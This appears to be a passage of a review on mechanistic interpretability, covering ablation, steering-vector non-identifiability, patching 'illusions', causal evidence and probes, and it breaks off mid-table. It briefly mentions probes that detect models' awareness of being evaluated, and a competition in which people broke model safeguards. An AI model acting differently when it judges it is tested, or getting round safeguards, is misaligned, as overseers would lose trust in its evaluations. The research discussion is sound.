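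Another hazard was that the software needed to change activations during a run made Llama 8B repeat itself in 13% of exchanges, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. This happened equally often with and without the removal, so it doesn't bias that comparison, but the model was not behaving normally. The last hazard arose in a search through hundreds of attention heads, where a threshold of two standard deviations above the shuffled average was so high for some heads that it excluded signals that were probably real. The same rule had worked for whole layers.

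### Why a null result is ambiguous

A null result may mean that the output doesn't depend on the direction, as with unit b in the toy network, but it could also have other causes.

When one component is ablated, another may take over, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Directional ablation at every layer prevents the model from writing to the same direction again, but the information may also lie along a different one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) proposes that some apparent compensation was already present before the ablation. Suppose one component raises an answer's score by 5, and a later component responds by lowering it by 3. Removing the first component also removes the later one's response, so the score falls by only 2. Ablating both components, or measuring what the later one does before and after the first is ablated, would reveal this.

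The direction may also be poorly estimated. If the network uses a direction $u$ and the researcher removes one whose cosine similarity with $u$ is $c$, a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the signal along $u$ remains. Researchers can roughly estimate $c$ by fitting the direction twice on separate data. Jalal-Kamali's two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If each was the true direction plus independent noise of the same size, $c^2$ is also about 0.82, and removal left only 18% of the signal. A regularised probe on the same data gave two directions with a similarity of only 0.29, so removing one of them would leave 71%. If the behaviour didn't change after that removal, it would be only weak evidence that the network doesn't use $u$.

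Finally, the effect may be too small for the sample to detect. The interval for Qwen 1.5B includes a cut of 4.8 points, the effect found in the 7B model, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The interval for Llama 8B excludes a cut that large but includes cuts of up to 2 points. Halving the width of the Llama interval would take about four times as many questions, or roughly 700.

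If a measure is already at its minimum or maximum, a test can't detect a further change in that direction, however large the sample. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe read a variable perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect. In one condition, the model gave no truthful answers before steering, so the test could have detected only an increase.

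## What a successful intervention shows about the mechanism

A successful intervention can mislead, just as a null result can. If adding a direction to the activations changes a behaviour, the researcher has found a way to control the output from inside the network. But the model may produce the behaviour by other means when nobody intervenes. Other directions may work just as well, or the added direction may act through a pathway that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs.

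### Why many vectors steer alike

Suppose a researcher adds a small multiple α of a vector v to the activation at one layer. To a first approximation, the output logits change by αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each number in the activation. Now take a vector n to which the logits don't respond, so that Jn = 0. Then

$$J(v+n) = Jv + Jn = Jv$$

and steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. Any multiple of n would do as well, so infinitely many vectors share one effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that no record of the outputs can single out one of them.

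Two vectors can steer equally well but be very different as signatures. In the toy network whose output copies a and ignores b, J is (1, 0), so (1, 0) and (1, −1) steer equally well. But a and b are always equal in ordinary runs, so the projection on (1, −1) is always 0 and can't be used to predict the output.

All the equivalent vectors have the same component along the directions that affect the logits, so the argument leaves less undetermined than it may seem to. Those directions also change from prompt to prompt, and v + n matches v everywhere only if n has no effect on the logits for any prompt. A large model may have no such n. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, checked the residual stream of GPT-2 small after layer 8 and found no direction to which all later components are insensitive. In practice the equivalence is probably only approximate.

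Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the effect of adding a random vector to a steering vector v in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They steered at the middle layer for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and computed v as the difference of means over 50 pairs of prompts. The random vector had length 1 and was at right angles to v. Classifiers scored the trait in the answers to 100 new prompts. The researchers compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait in both models. With 50, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

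They also replaced v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d stayed at or below about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and d was 0.19. However, d compares one steered model with another, not with the unsteered model, so a small d could also mean that neither vector changed the trait much.

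A vector at right angles to v can still affect the output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath did not check that Jn was 0 for their random vectors. Their logit measurements suggest that Jn was not 0. When the random vector was as long as v, adding it moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v had. For truthfulness in Qwen, v moved the logits by 113 units and the random vector moved them by a further 118.

The researchers instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector to v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector does, and this difference in distance alone would give a ratio of about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios all lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, so something besides distance may affect them.

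Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated how many directions have no effect on the output. Over 200 prompts, they found that activations varied noticeably along about 60 of Llama's 4,096 directions, and they treated the rest as inert. But the output may respond strongly to a push along a direction in which activations never vary by themselves. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same as those with no effect on the output. They also tested only two models, at their middle layers.

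The experiments show that adding an unrelated vector to v produces roughly the same level of the trait as v alone. Researchers who use random directions as a control hope for the same result and count it as evidence that v is special. The case for non-identifiability therefore depends mainly on the algebra.

### A push through an unused route

In November 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how a patch can activate a direction that is inactive in ordinary runs, which they called an interpretability illusion. Suppose a network has two hidden units. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers, while unit 2 feeds into later layers but is always 0. The hidden state is (1, 0) on input A and (0, 0) on input B.

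A researcher suspects that the direction (1, 1)/√2 carries the information and patches it from A into B. The projections on this direction are 1/√2 for A and 0 for B, so the patched state is

$$(0,0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} - 0\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

Patching along the direction gives unit 2 a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and this changes the output. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output, because later layers don't use unit 1 and unit 2 is 0 on both inputs. The patch works only because it turns the difference in unit 1 between the inputs into a change in unit 2, which does affect the output.

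With a third unit, the patch can imitate a real mechanism. In another of their examples, the network copies its input x to units 1 and 3 and keeps unit 2 at 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so without a patch it always equals x, and unit 3 carries the information. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. An input of 5 would give the same output, but the patch produces it without changing unit 3.

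This direction also passes a removal test, because directional ablation turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls from 5 to 0. So a direction that changes the output both when researchers add it and when they remove it may still act through a route the model does not use. Patching units 1 and 2 in full reveals this, because the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that receive their position signal, but it contributes little to the task. They trained a direction among its hidden units with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect, in this case making the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They trained another direction in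 the residual stream after layer 8.

The researchers then split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that has no effect on them. The MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, the researchers counted only the dimensions that affect the name movers' queries as read.

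| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
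| Only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that the name movers ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A 100% fall in the logit difference means that the two names tie on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly favoured the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part made little difference.

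Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the layer learned. They expect to find one in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components. Their evidence comes from this task and from factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a trained direction changed the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. The finding may explain why a method that edits a fact in one layer's weights also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

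### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They regard the effect as a fact about the network's geometry and see no reason why an informative direction should have no component in the dimensions that later layers ignore.

Their counterexample is unit 3 in the three-unit network. Both sides agree that this unit carries the information. Its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching with (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test unit 3 would be an illusion too.

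The patch gives 1.8 if the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than 1, keeps its original length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the patch gives 5. But the direction through units 1 and 2 then also gives 5, because the network's single output depends on only one direction, and both directions have the same component along it. The split therefore can't distinguish a used route from an unused one in this network. It is better at this in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

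Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. When they repeated the experiment, intervening on the MLP direction produced the intended answer in about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall by a large proportion without changing the answer. For example, it halves when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such an effect still matters because three components with effects of that size could together change the answer.

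In the factual-recall experiment, the researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might only return the answer from the other prompt and probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that cancel each other out, which patching one direction would separate. They think this is unlikely, because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would then need such a pair. They also concede that rotating the hidden units in the three-unit network could make the unused direction the meaningful one. Their argument therefore assumes that boundaries between components, such as MLP layers and attention heads, matter to the explanation.

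The two groups largely agree about the measurements but disagree about whether a route belongs to the explanation if it has an effect only in states that no input produces, such as (3, 2, 1). If a mechanism consists of the steps that actually cause the behaviour, such a route is not part of it, though the route may still help explain how the network responds to interventions.

### Which question an experiment answers

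*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a general way to compare a claim with its evidence. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which sorts questions into three rungs. In the table, h is an internal representation, y is the output and x₀ is a particular prompt. The notation "do" means setting h to a value instead of observing it.

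| Rung | Question | Quantity | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activity vary with the behaviour? | $p(y \mid h)$ | Whether the model uses the activity |
| Intervention | Does changing the activity change the behaviour? | $p(y \mid do(h = h'))$ | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds on other inputs |
| Counterfactual | On this run, would the output have been different if the activity had been? | $y_{h \leftarrow h'}(x_0)$ | Whether the same holds on other runs |

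Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. Even an experiment on the right rung may fail to distinguish between some hypotheses, such as v and every v + n. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

In activation patching, researchers patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and report that they have found the mechanism. The experiment shows that changing this set is enough to shift the output on average. It doesn't show that the model needs these components, or that no other set would have the same effect.

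Researchers often present the features of a sparse autoencoder as the model's own concepts. Their usual evidence is that the features reconstruct the model's activations accurately and that people can describe them, but many different sets of features, or dictionaries, can score similarly on both. To show that the features are the model's own concepts, researchers would need data in which the concepts vary independently enough that only one dictionary fits, ignoring differences in the order and scale of its features.

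The third case is steering. If adding a vector makes a model more polite, researchers can control politeness to that extent. This does not establish that the model has an internal variable for politeness, because the vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. For that claim, Joshi and colleagues would want to see that the effect transfers to other inputs and is specific to politeness, and ideally that interventions on the vector combine correctly with the model's other computations.

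A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to be stronger than the methods support. The researchers inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many authors use loosely. The result therefore shows how often the wording can be read too strongly, not how often the findings are wrong.

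A researcher can rerun a neural network on one prompt with one activation changed, keeping the weights and any random choices the same, and observe the result. This somewhat qualifies Joshi and colleagues' description of counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The hard part is deciding which value to insert and what else to hold fixed. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads compensate when researchers ablate the name movers, so the logit difference falls less than it would if the backup heads were held at their ordinary values. Whether the name movers were necessary on a given run therefore depends on which comparison the researcher means.

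### Tests that narrow the gap

Researchers can gather stronger evidence for a mechanism by predicting the result of a new intervention, checking how the effect reaches the output, and repeating these tests on different inputs.

| Test | Result that favours a circuit | Result that leaves a control handle | Result that leaves only a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of a new intervention | The output takes the specific value predicted, and doesn't change where the account predicts no change | The behaviour becomes more or less common, but the specific predictions fail | The activity predicts the behaviour, but changing it has no effect |
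| Path | Holding the named connections at their original values removes the effect, and changing only those connections reproduces it | The effect passes through other connections, or requires states that no input produces | There is no effect to trace |
| Shifted inputs | The same connections carry the effect, and the behaviour fails where the account predicts | The intervention still works, but through other connections | The activity still predicts the behaviour, but changing it does nothing |

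An advance prediction is useful only if rival accounts predict different results. The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream of GPT-2 small illustrates this. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the first name mentioned, Mary. In "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", it is the second, Anna.

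A researcher patches the direction from the prompt about Tom and Anna into the prompt about Mary and John. If the direction carries the position of the right name, the model should now answer "John", and a patch from a prompt where the right answer is also the first name should leave "Mary" in place. If the direction carries the name itself, the model should answer "Anna". If the patch only weakens the model's preference, "Mary" may still come first. Reporting only that the patch affects the answer wouldn't distinguish these explanations.

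The same kind of test would address the objection about single facts. If the direction trained to turn Paris into Rome encodes which city a landmark is in, patching it from a prompt about Big Ben should make the model answer London. If the model still answers Rome, or the patch has no effect, the researcher has at most found a way to produce one answer.

A successful intervention is stronger evidence for a mechanism when researchers write down their prediction first, because it is easy to find an explanation afterwards. Zhao and colleagues, for example, corrected two arithmetic mistakes by changing multiplication features in opposite directions. The same two successes would have given stronger support to an account that specified the direction of each change before the run. A circuit should also predict which individual prompts the model gets wrong, and error agreement measures how well it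 does so.

A test of a proposed path begins with the components at each end. About 91% of the length of Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction lies in the dimensions that the name movers' queries read, compared with about half for a random direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The S-inhibition heads also write to Makelov and colleagues' direction, as expected from the published circuit.

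Wu and colleagues traced where the position information enters. Interventions on a single trained direction gave the intended answer in about 11% of cases just before layer 8, 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% after the layer. Leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads, caused the largest losses. However, no single head was sufficient, and the information seemed to be spread across more of the layer than a few heads.

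Both results support the proposed route. A more direct test would patch the residual-stream direction while holding the name movers' queries at their original values. If the answer no longer changed, the effect must pass through those queries. If it still changed, the direction would also affect the answer through a route outside the published circuit.

Tracing how an intervention affects the output does not by itself show how the model normally produces the behaviour, because every successful intervention reaches the output by some route. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that steering vectors with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 acted through largely interchangeable circuits. However, they traced these circuits in the steered model, which may produce the behaviour differently from the unsteered one.

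A path test can leave more than one route possible. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors that improve reasoning, patched the attention heads of a late layer one at a time and found that no single head accounted for the vector's remaining effect. A vector trained to act just after the attention step worked as well as the original. Either the original vector bypasses attention or several heads carry its effect together.

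Repeating an intervention on shifted inputs shows how widely its effect holds, but a wide effect is not necessarily evidence for a circuit. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on names, objects, places and sentence templates not used in training, and the direction still acted through the unused route. Researchers therefore also need to repeat the path test on the new inputs.

When an intervention's effect fails to transfer to other inputs, the circuit may still be correct for the original ones. If the circuit account predicts the failure, the failure is even evidence for the account. For example, the account predicts GPT-2 small's extra errors on prompts that repeat both names. But a different mechanism might also fail on these prompts, so to connect the errors to the circuit, a researcher would have to show that they arise in the heads that detect the repetition.

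## Choosing the account that a purpose needs

A signature is enough for some purposes, and finding a circuit would add months of work but nothing useful. Even a very accurate signature is the wrong kind of evidence for other purposes.

### Flagging a behaviour at run time

A detector only has to be right often enough on the inputs it will receive, so researchers can test it without intervening on the model. At a minimum, they need to measure its false-alarm rate and the share of cases it catches on held-out data from the intended use, including new topics or templates. The detector should also do better than simple rules. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The researchers fitted one probe for each of six training sets at each of 80 layers and kept the best from each set. They compared these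 with rules based only on prompt length or special tokens, and with random probes that had the same statistical properties.

A region account supplies this evidence with little computation. A linear probe on 4,096 numbers takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly 16 billion. A few hundred labelled examples may be enough to fit the probe, but testing it takes more. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 ordinary runs will produce about one false alarm, too few for a reliable estimate. Most of the work is therefore in obtaining labels and realistic test data.

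If false alarms become much more common on new kinds of input, or a rule based on length works just as well, the signature was probably tracking something else. A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because with too few examples it can miss a signature that exists. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that control tasks show whether to trust a probe's success, but that judging whether a failure means anything takes a calculation of statistical power.

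### Diagnosing one wrong answer

To explain a particular error, a researcher needs to change a suspected internal step in that run and get the right answer. Many changes could push the output towards the right answer, so the researcher should also trace where the faulty value came from and check that the same change doesn't alter similar correct answers. Zhang and colleagues came close to this standard when they traced some of GPT-2 small's wrong names to information about the object in the sentence.

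Finding the cause of a model's error requires a circuit that reproduces the error. A circuit that gives the right answer where the model gave the wrong one leaves out the cause. The researcher needs few labels, only the right answer and some comparison prompts. The work takes more computation, however, because testing each component means running the model again, and someone has to interpret the results by hand.

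A signature describes what many wrong runs have in common, so it may not help with an individual run. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, for example, a probe trained to locate the failing step did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs.

### Changing a behaviour

Someone who only wants to change a behaviour needs to show that an intervention works on new prompts, has a larger effect than random changes of the same size, and does little damage elsewhere. They don't need to know how the model normally produces the behaviour, so a direction in activation space is often enough. Cheng and colleagues, for example, computed their directions for refusal from two sets of 128 prompts and used two further sets of 32 for validation. Applying a direction takes one addition per token, and most of the labour goes into finding the side effects.

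A researcher may also have changed the wrong thing. Suppose a steering vector comes from multiple-choice questions in which the target answer was always option A. If the researcher then swaps the options, a vector that represents the answer's meaning should make the model favour option B. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used tests of this kind and found that steering can still favour the old position. Steering individual attention heads gave a similar result.

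Two readings of the same signal may also lead to different interventions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a translation model whose internal signal could represent either gender or profession, which often predicts gender. Other researchers could reproduce the evidence for both readings, so choosing between them requires inputs for which they predict different results, such as sentences about male nurses.

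A circuit is worth finding when steering has too many side effects, because it can show where a smaller change would work. *LocUS* (2026) proposes a procedure that automatically selects attention heads and limits what it adds to them to a subspace related to the property being steered. This is promising if a few heads carry most of the relevant information, but sometimes they don't. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports results from probing each of 960 heads for information about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It took 526 heads to reach 80% of the total predictive signal, and the best 48 held only 15.8%. These shares are rough, since several heads may carry the same information and the model may not use all of it. Still, a region account seems more suitable than a small circuit for a property spread this widely.

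### Deciding whether two behaviours share a mechanism

If two behaviours share a mechanism, the parts found for one should also work for the other. They should do much better than the same number of random parts, and about as well as parts from a second search on the same behaviour. The second search matters because results vary between searches even for one behaviour, as with the Pythia circuits. This comparison requires finding at least two circuits and repeating each search, which takes a lot of computation but few labels.

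Cheng and colleagues carried out most of these checks and found that dissimilar steering vectors for refusal act through largely interchangeable circuits. A circuit with about 10% of the available edges recovered 85% of a vector's effect, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. Comparing the vectors alone would have suggested separate mechanisms. Similarly, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) fits separate directions for three reasons not to answer: an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge and a risk of harm. Even if these directions differ, that would not show that the model has three mechanisms.

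Lists of important components can also be hard to interpret. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compares how image-processing models find an object with how they judge the spatial relation between two objects. The researchers patched each attention head and ranked the heads by their effect on each task. The top-ten lists for the two tasks shared three heads in one model and two in each of two others. The researchers concluded that the tasks rely on largely distinct heads.

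That may be right, but two shared heads out of ten is far more than chance. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has 784 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.13 on average. Its two lists of fifty share three heads, about as many as random lists would. The tasks seem to have a few important heads in common and little else. However, most heads outside a few layers had effects near zero, so their ranks may be mostly noise. A second ranking for the same task, made with new images, would show how much of the difference between the lists is meaningful.

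### Arguing that a model will behave well on unseen inputs

No test covers every input a model might receive. The minimum evidence worth having is a correct advance prediction on inputs where rival accounts predict different behaviour.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed that a signature can support such predictions. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while the other also requires them to nest properly. The string ")(" passes only the first rule, and the training data contained no strings of this kind. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings but followed different rules on the new ones.

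The researchers examined the models' attention only on ordinary strings. In some heads, attention distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point had more closing than opening parentheses. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. A related pattern predicted behaviour in 79 models that turn statements into questions.

Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. In models with heads that consistently attended to the violations, accuracy on the nesting rule fell, as expected if those heads help to apply it. Accuracy rose in models with another kind of head, whose attention depends on how the string ends. Heads of this second kind were a good sign of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. The same ablation reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary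 and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. A circuit may therefore play a different role on unseen inputs than on the ordinary ones used to test it.

However, these predictions came from comparing hundreds of models whose behaviour on the new strings was easy to measure. A developer with one large model cannot make that comparison, and would instead need a mechanism or a series of successful predictions about that model.

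Researchers disagree about how complete a mechanistic account must be for this purpose. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue, one participant says an explanation of a large model must recover about 99% of its performance. The participant roughly estimates that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, measured from a very simple baseline, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, so it could omit the abilities that make GPT-4 a concern. Another participant replies that the important differences may lie in a few places, and that ablations disturb a model in ways that make an explanation look worse than it is. In the best example they discuss, researchers had explained 77% of the effect of a single attention head in GPT-2 small, or 30–40% with a more specific account.

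A circuit for a narrow task also explains little about a broad disposition such as honesty. Knowing how GPT-2 chooses between two names doesn't help predict whether a chat model will mislead a user, and honesty in different tasks may depend on different circuits. A signature can track broader behaviour, as the Assistant Axis does for persona drift, but it may combine several mechanisms that fail under different conditions.

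| Purpose | Least evidence | Account | Labels, computation and labour | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a behaviour | Few enough misses and false alarms on held-out data from the intended use, and better results than simple rules | Region | Hundreds of labels or more; very little computation; labour goes into test data | False alarms rise on new inputs, or a length rule does as well |
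| Diagnosing one wrong answer | Changing a traced step corrects the answer and leaves similar right answers alone | Circuit that reproduces the error | Few labels; many runs; much expert labour | The circuit gives the right answer where the model errs |
| Changing a behaviour | A specific effect on new prompts with small side effects | Region, tested by intervention | About a hundred examples of each kind; little computation; labour goes into finding side effects | The effect follows the wording or the position of the answer |
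| Deciding whether two behaviours share a mechanism | Parts work across behaviours about as well as across repeated searches | At least two circuits | Few labels; several searches; moderate to heavy labour | Repeated searches on one behaviour differ as much as searches on two |
| Arguing about unseen inputs | Advance predictions hold where rival accounts disagree | Circuit, signature or both | Labelled inputs of new kinds; heavy computation and labour | The account fits ordinary inputs but its predictions fail on new ones |

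### The case for working with regions

Andy Zou, who led the work on representation engineering, wants interpretability to improve systems that people use. In his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, he compares neural networks to a gas. The gas's particles move chaotically, but we can predict its behaviour from a short equation relating pressure, volume and temperature, without tracking any particle. Zou hopes to find similar rules for networks by studying large patterns of activity.

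Zou says a direction fitted on about 128 examples in a narrow format also works with different prompts, styles and settings. He also describes a method that trains a model to interrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers. In a public competition run by Gray Swan AI, where he worked, people broke the safeguards of 25 other models within about an hour, while some models trained with this method were still unbroken after a month. The unbroken models also used other techniques, so the competition doesn't measure how much this method contributed.

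Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, and Laura Hiscott give a more theoretical argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay published by AI Frontiers. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, in which countless weak interactions produce the behaviour. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if such a short account were adequate, one could probably build a far smaller model that worked as well. A short account will also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

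Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the record of mechanistic work is poor. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does one task. They found components that seemed to be involved, but these explained less of the behaviour when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because the autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

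A circuit usually covers one behaviour on a specified set of inputs, so the argument from size is less persuasive against it than against a short explanation of a whole model. For example, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement. The concern about unusual cases is better supported, since GPT-2 small's published circuits miss most of its rare errors, but it applies equally to regions. A direction of 4,096 numbers is about 8 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so it too must leave out most of what the model does. Defenders of region-level work can reasonably reply that, for the kinds of input they have tested, they measure a detector's performance directly and don't need a complete explanation.

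The gas analogy has a similar limit. The ideal gas law becomes inaccurate at high pressure and low temperature, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them start to matter. Physicists can predict this because they also have an account of the particles, but researchers have no comparable theory to predict when a direction in a network will stop working. Zou accepts that combining the two approaches could be interesting. When asked whether a measure of truthfulness would be robust enough to train against, he warned that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

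### Features of the activations and features of the model

Critics of region-level work argue that studying one layer's activations in isolation finds structure that the model may not use. Suppose a network treats its inputs x and y as independent, but every (x, y) pair in its data happens to lie on a curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a method that summarises activations may report it as an important feature, although no later step depends on it.

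A learned dictionary may also divide the activations differently from the model. For example, objects might come in ten colours and ten shapes, with later layers reading colour and shape separately. A dictionary could use 20 features, two of which are active for each object, or 100 features such as "red square", only one of which is active at a time. Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active at once, so they may learn the 100 combinations. The activations alone don't show which division the model uses.

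The third example is a layer of ten hidden units that approximates x². The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, which the output weights specify. The activations also vary along other directions, which are by-products of the approximation. Someone who looks only at the activations has no reason to single out the direction that matters, though it is obvious from the output weights. In a real layer, which computes many functions with overlapping units, the weights would be much harder to interpret.

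*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) supports this concern. Sparse autoencoders fitted to randomised transformers, which have learned little or nothing, scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to those fitted to trained transformers.

One objection is that the model uses a feature if steering or removing it changes the output as expected. The critics accept this as partial evidence, but a direction that only resembles the one the model uses would also change the output. Others point out that it is useful to know a model represents "red" and "square", even if it combines them differently. The critics answer that the raw activations also contain this information in some form, so almost any description would meet this standard. The critics overlook that people can read a list of concepts but not a list of 4,096 numbers.

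Another objection is that studying the weights directly isn't enough, because the same weights may be safe on one set of inputs and dangerous on another. Researchers still need to know what the inputs and activations mean. The critics want methods that also take into account how later layers use the activations, but they don't claim that their examples rule out work on activations. They also acknowledge that basic transcoders have some of the same problems.

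The argument matters most for diagnosis and for comparing mechanisms, because both depend on the model's own intermediate steps. It matters less for a detector. A detector that relies on the curve in the data will work as long as new inputs stay on the curve, though its users may get no warning when inputs leave it.

### Using a signature and a circuit together

A signature can reduce the work of finding a circuit by showing which runs to study and at which layer the behaviour becomes readable. The circuit can then show when to expect the signature to fail. For example, in the toy network where the output copies a, the circuit shows that a probe on b will fail whenever a and b differ.

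*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applies the first half of this procedure to trained models. Palit, Draye and colleagues found the layer at which a probe's score rises most sharply and traced an attribution graph back from the score. For a toxicity probe in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the model's next words. Ablating those found only in the output's graph left the score at 101.8 and changed every next word. Their reasoning results showed the same separation. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe's graph changed 25% of the next words.

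They also predicted how accurate a probe would be at each layer from 35 statistics of its graphs. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the actual accuracies, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's average. But anyone with labelled data can measure a probe's accuracy directly, so it would be more useful to predict from the graph which new inputs will make the probe fail. The main experiments did not test this.

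A circuit can also help simplify a steering vector. Cheng and colleagues used their patching results to set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero while keeping most of its effect. They found that the vectors work mainly by changing what attention heads copy. Holding every head's attention pattern fixed reduced the effect by only 8.83%.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest comparison between a combined method and a signature alone. Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five tasks, first on ordinary prompts and then on altered ones. They started with published accounts of the intermediate variables the model uses, and used interchange interventions to locate these variables in its activations.

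One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed such a variable properly. In the indirect-object task, the variable is whether the right answer is the first or the second name. The researchers take its internal value from a new prompt and insert it into runs on prompts the model is known to answer correctly. If the model chose the first name on the new prompt, the inserted value should make it choose the first name in the other runs too. The more often this happens, the more likely it is that the model answered the new prompt correctly.

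They compared this method with the model's confidence and with probes trained on right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUROC for two tasks. The first is the indirect-object task, with the original names and with names from another language. The second is judging whether a price lies within a range, in dollars and in another currency. The confidence row shows the best of several versions.

| Method | Original names | Names from another language | Dollars | Another currency |
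|---|---|---|---|---|
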